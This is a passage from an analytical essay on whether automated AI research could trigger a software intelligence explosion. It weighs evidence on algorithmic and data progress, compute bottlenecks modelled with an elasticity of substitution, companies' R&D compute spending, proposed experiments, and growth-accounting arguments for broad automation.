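But they also offer a different reading of the same evidence. Researchers may have developed methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. They had little reason to look for methods suited to a fixed budget, and they could not test methods that needed more compute than anyone had. A company with a fixed stock of chips would look for methods that suit that stock, as university laboratories already do to some extent. In support of this reading, training a model to the level of GPT-2 took 700 times less time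 in 2026 than in 2019. The time fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year, which Cunningham and colleagues attribute to better algorithms. Ho is less optimistic and suspects that large gains at fixed compute are hard to find, because people would otherwise have found them already.

Gundlach and colleagues also extrapolate a long way. Their LSTM experiments used less than about 10^17 calculations, but they apply the trend to training runs of about 10^22. They acknowledge that few people have studied how best to train large LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap between LSTMs and Transformers. A company with a fixed but enormous stock of chips could still benefit immediately from a new method that works only at large scale. It would lose only the further gains that its existing methods would have brought as compute grew. How much that loss lowers r depends on how often researchers make new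 discoveries as important as the Transformer, and there have been too few to estimate that rate.

### Better data

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better training data is another reason models have improved so much while their designs have changed so little. Developers once trained language models on raw text from the web. They now filter that text heavily, add text written by other models, and choose material close to the tasks they care about. They also spend a lot on data. Ho notes that Surge AI, which supplies training data, had more than a billion dollars in revenue.

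Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text, then trained small models on different combinations. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text improved efficiency 12-fold, while replacing the recipe improved it 3.7-fold. Making both changes improved it about 15-fold, well below the product of the two separate gains. That is a 1.57-fold improvement per year, which would put r at only 0.4 if research effort tripled each year.

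Data may matter less in the largest systems, though. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has to be selective about what it learns, whereas a large one can absorb poor text along with good. They also think better designs helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, a benefit that measures of efficiency at small scale leave out. Millidge, too, sees signs that algorithms have recently begun to contribute more. These include new model designs, a new training method called Muon and the success of reinforcement learning, though that success also depended on better data.

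Who produces the better data matters for the AI-research-first view. If progress depended on experts who write examples and on a finite supply of human text, a count of AI researchers leaves out much of the effort. Where spending on such data grew faster than research staff, the usual estimates of r are too high. Most of the text collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same web crawl, and filtering can improve a fixed stock of text only up to a limit.

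But AI could do the filtering. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out to Patel and Han that many past improvements came from trying different data and measuring the results, and automated researchers could do a lot of this. Ho adds that gains from data may depend less on ever-larger training runs than gains from the Transformer did. So if Millidge is right, the problem Gundlach and colleagues identified is less serious, and an explosion could come partly from AI that builds better practice tasks for other AI.

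### Counting researchers while chips multiply

Most estimates of r for AI measure research effort by the number of researchers, although researchers also had far more compute each year. Suppose staff and chips both triple in a year, each contributes half of research effort, and efficiency also triples. Total effort has then tripled, so r is 1. If only the staff had tripled, effort would have grown by a factor of just 1.7. The returns to labour alone are therefore 0.5, which is the figure that matters when hardware is fixed. With the same growth in staff and chips, even a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency gives returns to labour of only about 1.05.

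Eth and Davidson allowed for this by halving their range for r in a world where the supply of chips stops growing. However, the equal weights in the example are a guess, and the right correction depends on how much of the research input is actually compute.

Headcount can also make r look too low, because new recruits to a fast-growing field may be less productive than the people already there. If staff and efficiency both triple each year but useful labour only doubles, r is 1.6 rather than 1. The choice of whom to count matters even more. Staff at the leading companies have grown quickly from a small base, but those companies also use ideas from universities and neighbouring fields. If the whole community that contributes to AI software grows by only half each year, the same tripling of efficiency gives an r of 2.7. Chan and colleagues add that exceptional researchers, such as Radford in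 Tadepalli's example, may also make r higher than a headcount suggests.

### What each view predicts

If the AI-research-first view is right, efficiency should keep improving for training runs of a fixed size, whether measured against recent models or LSTMs. Software should also improve faster than before at a company whose research labour grows much faster than its supply of chips. If the broad-automation view is right, efficiency gains should shrink when training runs stop growing, and extra research labour without extra chips should make little difference.

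Ho observes that AI became more capable over the year to early 2026 even though training compute grew little, which fits the first prediction better than the second. But this is weak evidence, because companies were also buying more data and the total stock of AI chips was still growing more than threefold a year. For most of the historical record, labour, chips and data have grown together, and when they do, both views predict similarly rapid progress.

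## Evidence on whether computing power for experiments limits AI research

In a software intelligence explosion, research labour would grow enormously while the stock of chips stayed the same, which has never happened in AI. Suppose a company employs 1,000 researchers and has enough chips for 1,000 experiments a day, so each researcher can test one idea a day. If a million automated researchers take over and the company buys no more chips, each can test one idea every 1,000 days. They would probably choose their tests better than people do, run smaller ones and stop failing ones early. People who expect a bottleneck can accept this and still argue that once the waste is gone, further progress takes more tests, and that the number needed keeps rising as good ideas get harder to find.

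Running automated researchers also takes up chips that could otherwise run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement from July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for "internal coding inference" (running models that write code for its own staff) had grown 100-fold in six months. They guess that it is still a small part of research spending.

### How fixed chips put a ceiling on research

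Economists usually describe this kind of limit with a formula in which the elasticity of substitution, σ, stays constant. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write it for AI research, where F is the total research input, K is compute for experiments, L is research labour and γ is the weight of compute:

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

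When σ is exactly 1, this becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), the version that Davidson and Houlden used in their simulation.

The ceiling on F is the value it approaches as labour (L) grows without limit and compute (K) stays fixed. If K and L both start at 1, F does too. If σ is 0.7, the exponent on L is −0.43, so the labour term shrinks towards zero and F approaches γ^(−2.33), where γ is the weight on compute. This ceiling is about 5 with equal weights (0.5^(−2.33)) and about 17 if labour has 70 percent of the weight (0.3^(−2.33)). If σ is 1 or more, F can grow without limit.

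| σ | Weight of labour | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 50% | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.7 | 70% | 3.9 | 13 | 16 | 17 |
| 5/6 (0.83) | 50% | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 10/11 (0.91) | 50% | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 50% | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | none |

Small differences in σ matter little for the first tenfold increase in labour but much more after that. Davidson and Houlden assume that full automation raises research labour 900-fold. With equal weights, that multiplies research input by 30 if σ is 1, but only by about 4.5 if σ is 0.7. Duplicated work reduces the effect further. At their middle value for duplication, even unlimited labour would make software progress only about 2.6 times as fast when σ is 0.7, compared with the eightfold jump at the start of their median case.

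Erdil and Barnett took the 0.7 figure from Oberfield and Raval's 2014 study of American manufacturing. They didn't show why a software explosion would then fizzle out within one order of magnitude, but the formula supports their claim. With equal weights, 1 percent more labour adds 0.5 percent to research input at the start, 0.42 percent once labour has grown 2.2-fold, and 0.27 percent once it has grown tenfold. If the returns to labour alone start at 1.2, Davidson and Houlden's median for r, they fall to 1 after a 2.2-fold improvement in software and to about 0.65 after a tenfold improvement. When returns are below 1, progress continues but no longer accelerates.

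Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1 and chips are fixed, software progress can keep accelerating only if better software makes the next improvement easier to find. In that case, human researchers could have set off an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible. A large temporary gain is still possible under a ceiling. Even a fivefold speed-up would produce several years of software progress in one year if diminishing returns took a year to erode it.

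### What AI companies' purchases reveal

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research itself, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company keeps its costs as low as it can, then the amount of compute it buys per researcher depends on relative prices. With w for the wage and p for the price of compute:

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

For example, if wages double relative to the price of compute and the company responds by buying six times as much compute per researcher, σ is about 2.6.

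From 27 yearly observations, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies had increased their compute per employee by a larger factor than the relative price had fallen, so labour's share of the cost fell. Companies do this when one input is a good substitute for the other. If the estimate is right, a fixed supply of chips would not cap research output.

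But researchers may need experiments of a certain size more than they need raw compute. As the leading models grow, experiments may have to grow too in order to reveal anything about them. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a version in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments, measured as research compute divided by the compute for training the company's models. Such experiments had become more expensive relative to wages, and companies had spent a growing share of their budgets on them. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or of 0.42 after allowing for errors in the data. σ cannot be negative in the model, so the natural reading is that it is close to zero and that extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra experiments. Even with the larger standard error, Erdil and Barnett's 0.7 is only just inside the 95 percent range.

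A statistical argument favours the frontier-experiments version. If raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the equation should have left the estimate of σ roughly unchanged, but the estimate fell sharply. The raw-compute version, however, has better data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio that *The Information* had reported for OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which partly explains why the frontier-experiments version fits the data so closely.

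Other weaknesses affect both estimates. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The AI boom also raised wages, hiring and chip purchases at the same time, so it is hard to tell which changes were responses to prices. Whitfill and Wu got similar results when they varied the sample and the measurements, but these checks can't establish which version of the equation is correct. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which calls the findings inconclusive.

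### How companies divide their research compute

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, compared with $1.8 billion on running models for customers. These totals come from documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. Epoch also estimated that the training runs that produced released models cost roughly $500 million of the $5 billion. For GPT-4.5, the largest of these runs, it assumed between 40,000 and 100,000 chips working for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour.

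In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) repeated the analysis for two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending before going public. Final runs took 22.6 percent of the research and development compute budget at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI. MiniMax spent $141 million in all and Z.ai $216 million, so final runs account for a minority of spending at companies far smaller than OpenAI too. MiniMax's figure is uncertain because about 40 percent of its estimated training cost comes from one video model, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million.

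Besides experiments, the spending outside the final training runs covers producing artificial training data and training models that the companies never released. Experiments also account for a smaller share of the actual computation than of the spending, which is what the percentages measure, because chips sit idle more often during experiments while researchers fix failed jobs or wait between runs.

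Even so, these companies evidently spend most of their research compute on finding out what works. Denain and Wu note that a competitor who already knows what works could reproduce the result for a fraction of the cost. Automated researchers with excellent judgement could make a similar saving, but only up to a limit. If they had chosen every design correctly without testing, OpenAI could have built its 2024 models with about a tenth of the compute, which would be a large gain but could happen only once.

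A large budget for experiments shows that compute has a large weight in the formula, not that σ is low. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) put compute's share of research spending at 59 to 75 percent and used two thirds as their central figure. If σ is 0.7, a weight of two thirds lowers the ceiling from 5 to about 2.6. If σ is 1, there is no ceiling, but the returns to labour alone are only a third of the returns to labour and compute together. Correcting for this brings all of their central estimates of r below 1. But spending shares are an imperfect guide to these weights, because a company may buy chips before it needs them or pay more than a competitive price for them.

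The new figures also cast doubt on Whitfill and Wu's fixed ratio. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though the final training run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5. If R&D spending can rise while the compute used for final training runs falls within a year, the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run is far from constant.

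### Whether better researchers need fewer chips

Davidson answered Erdil and Barnett within weeks, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He accepts that the bottleneck is one of the best objections to a software explosion, but he doubts that an estimate from manufacturing can settle whether it would prevent one. In factory studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically changes by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods. Davidson cites the economist Charles Jones's explanation that firms at first have no good use for a sudden supply of labour and later invent methods that suit it. Fast-thinking AI might invent such methods in days or weeks.

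Factory studies also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who write forecasts about AI, asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if everyone doing research at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median guess was six times. This is a guess by eight people, but with equal weights and a σ of 0.7, it is a bigger speedup than an unlimited number of ordinary researchers could achieve.

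Erdil and Barnett had conceded that the comparison with other industries was weak evidence, but they still thought it was the right starting point. They also observed that, among the software fields they had studied, AI had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, both about three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that the compute matters. They added that programming tools had automated much of the work in research without dramatically accelerating it. As they said, the point about tools is better evidence about tasks within research than about experiments. They were also writing before AI wrote most of the code at AI companies.

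Davidson considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful, because a company with unlimited expert labour could optimise every part of its software, design better experiments and stop failing ones early. At equal weights, a ceiling of 30 or more requires σ above about 0.83, so he thinks σ is most likely between that value and 1. His argument relies on intuition about a situation nobody has seen, and he acknowledges that a sceptic could simply accept a low ceiling.

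Chan and colleagues argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers or if they worked a tenth as fast, so a large increase in labour could plausibly have a large effect. But the formula predicts a dramatic slowdown whether σ is 1 or 0.7. With equal weights, removing nine tenths of the researchers makes research 3.2 times slower if σ is 1 and 4.2 times slower if σ is 0.7. When computing power can't easily replace researchers, removing researchers slows research more, and adding them speeds it up less.

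Much of the remaining disagreement is about small experiments. Developers already train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and use it to predict how a large model will perform. If a test at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, however, this is a one-time increase in the number of useful experiments. To keep removing the bottleneck, AI would have to become able to learn from smaller and smaller tests.

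The evidence on whether small tests are enough is discouraging for Davidson. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest essay for Epoch, calls this question a crux of the debate. His team at the University of Chicago found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. This agrees with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that most measured progress came from inventions whose benefits grow with scale. But both results come from a period when compute was growing fast. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on compute mixed, partly because more research might produce better ways to extrapolate from small tests.

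Davidson's most important reply is that better software reduces the compute that experiments need. When software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Both inputs in the formula double, so research input doubles whatever the value of σ. This removes the ceiling, and progress accelerates as long as r, measured for labour and experiments together, is above 1. The same reasoning would lower Whitfill and Wu's estimate of 2.58 towards 1, because the price of useful compute would have fallen even faster than the rental price of chips.

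This reply fails if researchers need to test ideas on models close in size to the largest one, because the company will use the same efficiency gain to make its largest model more capable. In their frontier-experiments version, Whitfill and Wu assume that researchers do need such tests. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, yet software progress hasn't slowed. That argument is weaker for a single company. A developer that multiplies its training and experiment budgets by 100 can still run as many near-frontier tests as before, and the leading developers have raised both budgets.

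A company could also stop making its largest model larger for a while and use each gain in efficiency to train equally capable models with less computing power. The computing power needed for each test would fall at the same rate. An intelligence explosion of this kind would at first increase the number of automated researchers but not their ability. The company could then use them all to develop a more capable successor.

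Time may limit AI research even if chips are plentiful. Ho and Whitfill point out that the usual equations allow unlimited researchers to make unlimited progress instantly. In reality, even infinitely many researchers as good as Alec Radford couldn't make unlimited progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

Davidson was less confident than his list of replies might suggest. He gave a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute would grow by at least five orders of magnitude within a year on fixed hardware, and he was unsure whether he and Epoch disagreed about the outcome. He expects the bottleneck to matter little early on and perhaps a great deal after a few orders of magnitude. But at the lower end of his preferred range for σ, it would matter sooner than that. With a σ of 0.83, a thousandfold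 increase in labour already yields only a third of what it would yield with a σ of 1.

### Experiments that could measure the bottleneck

Ho and Whitfill think that more statistical work on existing data would add little, and they propose experiments instead. One is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they discover. Random assignment matters because companies normally give more compute to the projects and people they already consider promising. Another is to test how many of the methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. They also propose experiments on how much progress comes from better data. Patel and Han have since done this for small models by comparing old and new training text.

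In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed a randomised trial among the evidence they would like AI companies to produce. Their version would vary how much labour and compute each team receives. Because it would be expensive, they suggest using AI systems instead of human researchers. A cheaper option would be for companies to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both.

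The survey could distinguish between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, but it couldn't settle the disagreement between Davidson on one side and Erdil and Barnett on the other. If σ is near zero, doubling only the number of researchers adds almost nothing. If σ is 0.7, doubling them raises research input by 38 percent, compared with 41 percent if σ is 1. No manager can judge such a small difference. A trial would have to change the ratio of labour to compute much more, perhaps a hundredfold. No company can hire a hundred times as many people for a trial, but it could run a hundred times as many automated researchers on a small problem.

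Some recent tests of AI agents come close to this design. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compares coding agents that work under a compute budget and may run up to 40 counted experiments. Across 312 runs, the same agent with the same model tended to score higher in runs where it used more of its budget, with a correlation of 0.55. However, the agents chose how much compute to use, so the correlation could also arise because agents continue when their search is going well. All 95 runs that used less than a quarter of the budget still completed their 40 experiments, using methods that needed less compute. Agents can therefore run the same number of experiments with less compute, but the correlation suggests that their results may be worse.

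*TasteVal* (2026) holds compute fixed and varies the researcher. An AI system or a human expert decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent carries out the experiments. Each run is limited to 40 hours on a single chip and 120 hours of elapsed time. Comparing scores under this limit shows how much good judgement can achieve with a given amount of compute, which Davidson's argument depends on. To estimate σ, the test would also have to vary the number of chips and researchers.

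All of these tests are far below the scale of a leading model, and Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that this limits what outsiders can learn. Checking whether a discovery still works in the largest training runs requires paying for one of those runs. The companies that can afford one also have the records that would improve the existing estimates. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring these companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

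## Growth accounts and job descriptions as evidence for broad automation

Besides the argument about chips and experiments, Erdil and Barnett use national statistics, which cover every kind of research and go back decades. They think research has contributed less to economic growth than people assume, and that research jobs are harder to automate than they look. They were answering a belief common among the heads of AI companies, that AI will do most of its good through research. Sam Altman of OpenAI, for example, had written that AI's effect on scientific progress would probably "surpass everything else".

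### How growth accounting works

Labour productivity is output per hour of work. Economists attribute some of its growth to giving each worker more capital, such as machines, buildings and software, and some to a more educated or experienced workforce. The rest is growth in total factor productivity, or TFP. If a bakery buys a second oven and its bakers make more bread per hour, the gain comes from capital. Reorganising the morning shift so that the same bakers make more bread with the same ovens raises TFP instead. New technology raises TFP, but so do better management, economies of scale and the movement of workers to more productive firms.

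With g for a yearly growth rate and α for capital's share of income, the calculation is:

g(output per hour) = α × g(capital per hour) + (1−α) × g(skill per hour) + g(TFP)

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) shows that capital per hour in American business grew 2.5 percent a year from 1987 to 2025. Capital's share of income is roughly 0.35, so this growth adds about 0.9 percentage points a year to labour productivity. The full breakdown, which runs to 2024, has two entries for research and development (R&D). Its rounded parts don't add up exactly.

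| Source of growth in output per hour, 1987–2024 | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More capital per hour | 0.9 |
| – of which R&D that firms own | 0.1 |
| More skilled workforce | 0.3 |
| Total factor productivity | 0.9 |
| – of which spillovers from private R&D | 0.2 |
| Total | 2.0 |

Erdil and Barnett used an earlier edition of these figures, covering 1988 to 2022. Labour productivity grew about 1.9 percent a year and TFP about 0.8 percent, of which private R&D accounted for 0.2 points. For public R&D, they used *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023), which attributed about a quarter of TFP growth to it, or another 0.2 points. Private and public R&D together therefore accounted for 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or about a fifth of labour productivity growth. More capital per hour accounted for about half.

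In the American economy, 1 percent more labour raises output by about 0.6 percent, which they think is around five times the effect of 1 percent more R&D, implying that R&D's effect is about 0.12 percent. At those elasticities, doubling all labour raises output by 52 percent, while doubling R&D raises it by 9 percent. The economy also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour.

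Erdil and Barnett's claim is about explicit R&D, which they distinguish from technological progress as a whole because new technology also needs infrastructure, tools and a great deal of work by people who aren't researchers. They don't deny that technology drives long-run growth, and they accept that AI used only for R&D would probably add at least a few percentage points a year to economic growth.

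### What the accounts miss

The figure of 0.2 points for private R&D leaves out the returns to the company that does the research. When a drug company develops a treatment, it earns money from the treatment, and its competitors learn from the research. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Note on Public R&D and Productivity Growth* (2012) explains that the estimate includes only the benefit to competitors, because the accounts already count the company's research spending among its inputs. The company's own returns appear under capital, where R&D contributes 0.1 points a year. Adding them raises R&D's total contribution from 0.4 to 0.5 points, and its share of productivity growth from a fifth to about a quarter.

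This omission also weakens a check that Erdil and Barnett offer. The United States invests about $5 trillion a year in capital and $1 trillion in private R&D, which matches the five-to-one ratio between the contributions of capital and R&D to productivity growth. One would expect this match if companies invest sensibly and both kinds of investment face similar diminishing returns. But companies invest for the returns they will earn themselves, and the 0.2 points for R&D exclude those returns, so the match is probably a coincidence.

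Even the 0.2 points depend heavily on an assumption. The Bureau of Labor Statistics multiplies the estimated annual increase in the country's stock of private research by an assumed return of 30 percent, then divides by the previous year's output. It doesn't observe spillovers directly. In an economy that produces $10 trillion, a $70 billion increase in the stock would add $21 billion, or 0.2 percent. If the true return were 60 percent, the contribution would be twice as large. The 30 percent figure comes from many studies of firms, industries and individual projects. The Bureau had much less evidence on public research, for which it assumed a return of 10 percent.

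Fieldhouse and Mertens get a very different answer for public research. They examined every major change since the Second World War in the research budgets of five federal agencies, selected those that other influences on productivity were unlikely to have caused, and tracked productivity afterwards. Clear gains appeared only 8 to 15 years after increases in non-defence research. The implied return was 140 to 210 percent a year, at least fourteen times the Bureau's assumption. Their December 2025 revision lowers the share of TFP growth attributed to public research from a quarter in the 2023 version to about a fifth, which barely changes Erdil and Barnett's total. The results for defence research were too imprecise to support a conclusion. R&D's contribution can't be treated as a measured quantity in the way that hours of work can, because the delays are so long and the methods give such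 different results.

The accounts also attribute a large share of growth to capital, but some of that share results from research. A better machine tool makes it worthwhile to buy more machine tools, and growth accounting counts those purchases under capital. If capital eventually grows in step with output and α is 0.35, a 1 percent rise in TFP raises output by about 1.5 percent in the long run. The usual accounts put the extra half a percent under capital. Crediting it to research instead raises research's contribution from 0.5 points to almost 0.8, or about 40 percent of productivity growth.

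Charles Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, applies this accounting to American income per person, which has grown about 2 percent a year since the 1950s. Capital adds nothing in this version because the ratio of capital to output has been steady. More education accounts for 0.5 percentage points, a larger share of people in work for 0.2, and a better match between people and jobs for 0.3, as discrimination against women and Black Americans declined. Jones attributes the remaining 1.0 points, half of all growth, to new ideas. This figure is closer to an upper limit on the contribution of formal R&D than an estimate of it, because Jones gets it by subtraction and it therefore includes ideas from people who start companies or improve a process on the job, which Erdil and Barnett exclude from R&D.

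A fair range for R&D's share is therefore about a quarter to a half. This weakens the argument only modestly. Erdil and Barnett anticipated the objection and found that even if R&D causes all TFP growth, its elasticity rises only to about 0.3, half the elasticity for labour. We can reconstruct this figure from Jones's value of about 3 for β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find in the economy as a whole. If researchers don't duplicate each other's work, r is 1/3, so doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by 26 percent.

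### When AI workers are scarce

The comparison of elasticities assumes that AI increases every kind of labour by the same percentage. Early on, AI workers may be scarce or expensive to run, in which case it matters where a limited number of them would be most useful.

If AI supplied extra work equal to 1 percent of the country's labour, spreading it across the economy would raise output by 0.6 percent. Research labour costs only about a twentieth as much as all labour, so putting the same AI workers into research would increase research labour by about 20 percent. At an elasticity of 0.12, that would eventually raise output by 2.2 percent. This estimate is slightly too high, because the 0.12 includes the contribution of laboratories and equipment. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, puts labour at about two thirds of R&D spending, which would make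 the elasticity for researchers alone about 0.08 and the gain 1.5 percent. On Erdil and Barnett's own figures, society would therefore gain more by putting the first AI workers into research.

Much of the benefit of research goes to firms other than the one that did it, and Erdil and Barnett rightly point out that this weakens the incentive to use AI for research. An AI company that improves its own models can keep more of the benefit than most firms, since it can use the improvement at once and may keep it secret for a while.

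The ranking changes when AI labour is plentiful. With an elasticity of 0.6, ten times as much labour across the economy would make output four times as large. Ten times as much R&D alone would raise output by about a third with an elasticity of 0.12, and roughly double it with an elasticity of 0.33. These calculations apply the elasticities to changes far larger than those economists have observed, but they favour broad automation by a wide margin.

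R&D's share of past growth is a poor forecast of its future share. An input's contribution to growth is the elasticity of output with respect to that input, multiplied by the input's growth rate. The stock of R&D that American firms own has grown by only 4.7 percent a year since 1987, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If AI raised research effort by 50 percent in a single year, the increase would eventually add about 5 percent to output, even at an elasticity of 0.12. R&D could therefore account for a fifth of past growth and most of the growth in some later decade without any change in how productive research is.

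Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, note that GDP also poorly measures longer and healthier lives, which are a main aim of R&D. They calculate the average benefit of a dollar of R&D by dividing the value of permanently higher output by the cost of the research. With growth of 1.8 percent, R&D spending of 2.7 percent of GDP and a discount rate of 5 percent, a dollar of R&D yields about $13 in benefits if R&D causes all the growth, and about $2.70 if it causes only a fifth. R&D can cause a small share of growth and still have a high return because it is also a small share of spending.

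### What researchers do at work

Erdil and Barnett's argument from job content starts with medical scientists, for whom O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, lists 14 tasks. Erdil and Barnett judged that six of these need only abstract reasoning, by which they mean skill with language, logic and mathematics, including writing reports and code. The six are standardising drug dosages, teaching, writing articles, applying for grants, and two kinds of advisory work. The other eight include preparing tissue samples, handling toxic materials and operating electron microscopes. Only one of the five most important tasks is among the six. The six make up 43 percent of the tasks, or 40 percent when all the tasks are weighted by O*NET's importance scores.

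Some of these tasks could easily be labelled the other way. Planning a study of a disease is mostly desk work, yet it counts as needing more than reasoning, while conferring with health departments counts as reasoning alone. But the job includes laboratory work however its tasks are labelled. In O*NET OnLine's *Medical Scientists, Except Epidemiologists*, 43 percent of those surveyed use their hands continually or almost continually to handle objects and tools, and 64 percent wear protective equipment every day.

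To cover more kinds of research work, Erdil and Barnett gave GPT-4.5 the task lists for 12 common R&D occupations. The model sorted the tasks into those that require only abstract reasoning, those that require complex computer use but no physical presence, and those that require physical presence. It classified much of the work as requiring more than abstract reasoning.

This is a quick way to label many tasks, but it is weak evidence. A single model assigned the labels from one-line descriptions, and Erdil and Barnett don't report comparing them with the judgement of people who do the jobs. A description like "conduct research to develop methodologies" could fit any of the three groups. The description also omits how long the task takes and whether anyone would still need to do it if AI ran the project.

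Task lists can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making a job look easier to automate than it is. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* discusses GDPval, a test of realistic tasks from many occupations that OpenAI built with hundreds of experts. GPT-5.2 reached the level of industry experts soon after the test came out, yet AI's effects on the economy remained muted. Evidently, an AI can do the tasks on a list without being able to do the whole job. This supports Erdil and Barnett's emphasis on long projects and coordination with colleagues. It also gives reason to doubt that AI research will be easy to automate just because every item in the job description looks digital.

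### AI research as a special case

The job description does look digital. Of the 15 tasks in O*NET OnLine's *Computer and Information Research Scientists*, only the maintenance of network hardware clearly calls for hands. More than half involve managing or coordinating people, such as scheduling work, training subordinates and approving budgets. So the physical half of Erdil and Barnett's argument hardly applies to AI research, whereas the half about coordination does. Some of that coordination exists only because the staff are human, though. A team of AI researchers would still have to divide up the work, but it wouldn't need anyone to sit on a hiring panel. (The occupation is also only a rough match for the staff of an AI company.)

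Benjamin Jones offers a way to estimate how much the mix of tasks matters. He treats research as many tasks that are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 in the main example. Machines initially do half the tasks and account for a third of the spending. If AI then takes over a quarter of the tasks that people still do, and every machine becomes infinitely productive, research speeds up at most fourfold. The limit rises to 9 times if AI takes over half of those tasks, and to 225 times if it takes over 90 percent.

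The condition that every machine becomes infinitely productive is hard to meet in a medical laboratory, where the machines include centrifuges and microscopes. Jones expects modest gains in drug development and particle physics even with superintelligent AI, and potentially enormous ones in pure mathematics and software design, where thinking is nearly all of the work. AI research has features of both groups, since it is software design that depends on experiments. Jones's model also shows that AI can greatly speed up research without taking over a researcher's whole job, although Erdil and Barnett's argument about job content mostly concerns complete automation.

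There are other reasons to think companies will try to automate AI research early, whatever happens in medicine. If capable AI workers are expensive at first, companies will use them to replace expensive people, and AI researchers are among the best-paid employees. Failures also matter less in research than in most work. One excellent idea can make up for many bad ones, provided that testing the bad ones doesn't use too much compute, whereas a surgeon has to be reliable every time. And no regulator requires a licensed human to design a training run. These reasons don't prove that AI research will be automated first, but they do mean that the difficulty of automating R&D in general is a poor guide to the difficulty of automating AI research.

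### Economic value and AI progress

Even perfect growth accounts would be little help in predicting whether AI software is about to improve faster. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, about half a percent of US private R&D. If that money had the same spillovers as the average research dollar, it would add 0.001 percentage points to annual growth, far too little to notice. Yet AI software was becoming perhaps three to ten times as efficient every year. A software explosion could be well under way before it showed up in national productivity figures.

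Returns to research also vary too much between fields for the average to stand in for any one of them. Charles Jones reports values of β that range from 0.2 for transistors on a chip to 6 or 7 for corn and soybean yields. Ignoring duplication, those correspond to an r of about 5 for chips and 0.15 for crops, with the whole economy in between at about a third. The estimates of r for software that Erdil published with Besiroglu and Ho are mostly near or above 1. Erdil and Barnett accept that a software explosion would be about as likely as not if researchers were the only input. Their argument that it is unlikely rests on the need for compute, not on the growth accounts.

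Their claim about economic value holds up fairly well. If AI becomes able to do nearly all work, most of the added output will probably come from ordinary jobs, even if R&D matters two or three times as much as they estimated. The claim that broad automation will also be what speeds up AI needs further argument, because AI that saves a hospital a million dollars does nothing for AI research until some of the money reaches a company that spends it on chips, data or experiments.

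## Growth models that include both AI research and the wider economy

Some growth models include two feedback loops, one in which the wider economy funds more chips and one in which AI improves its own software. Economists can use these models to work out how much automation, and of what kind, would make growth keep accelerating.

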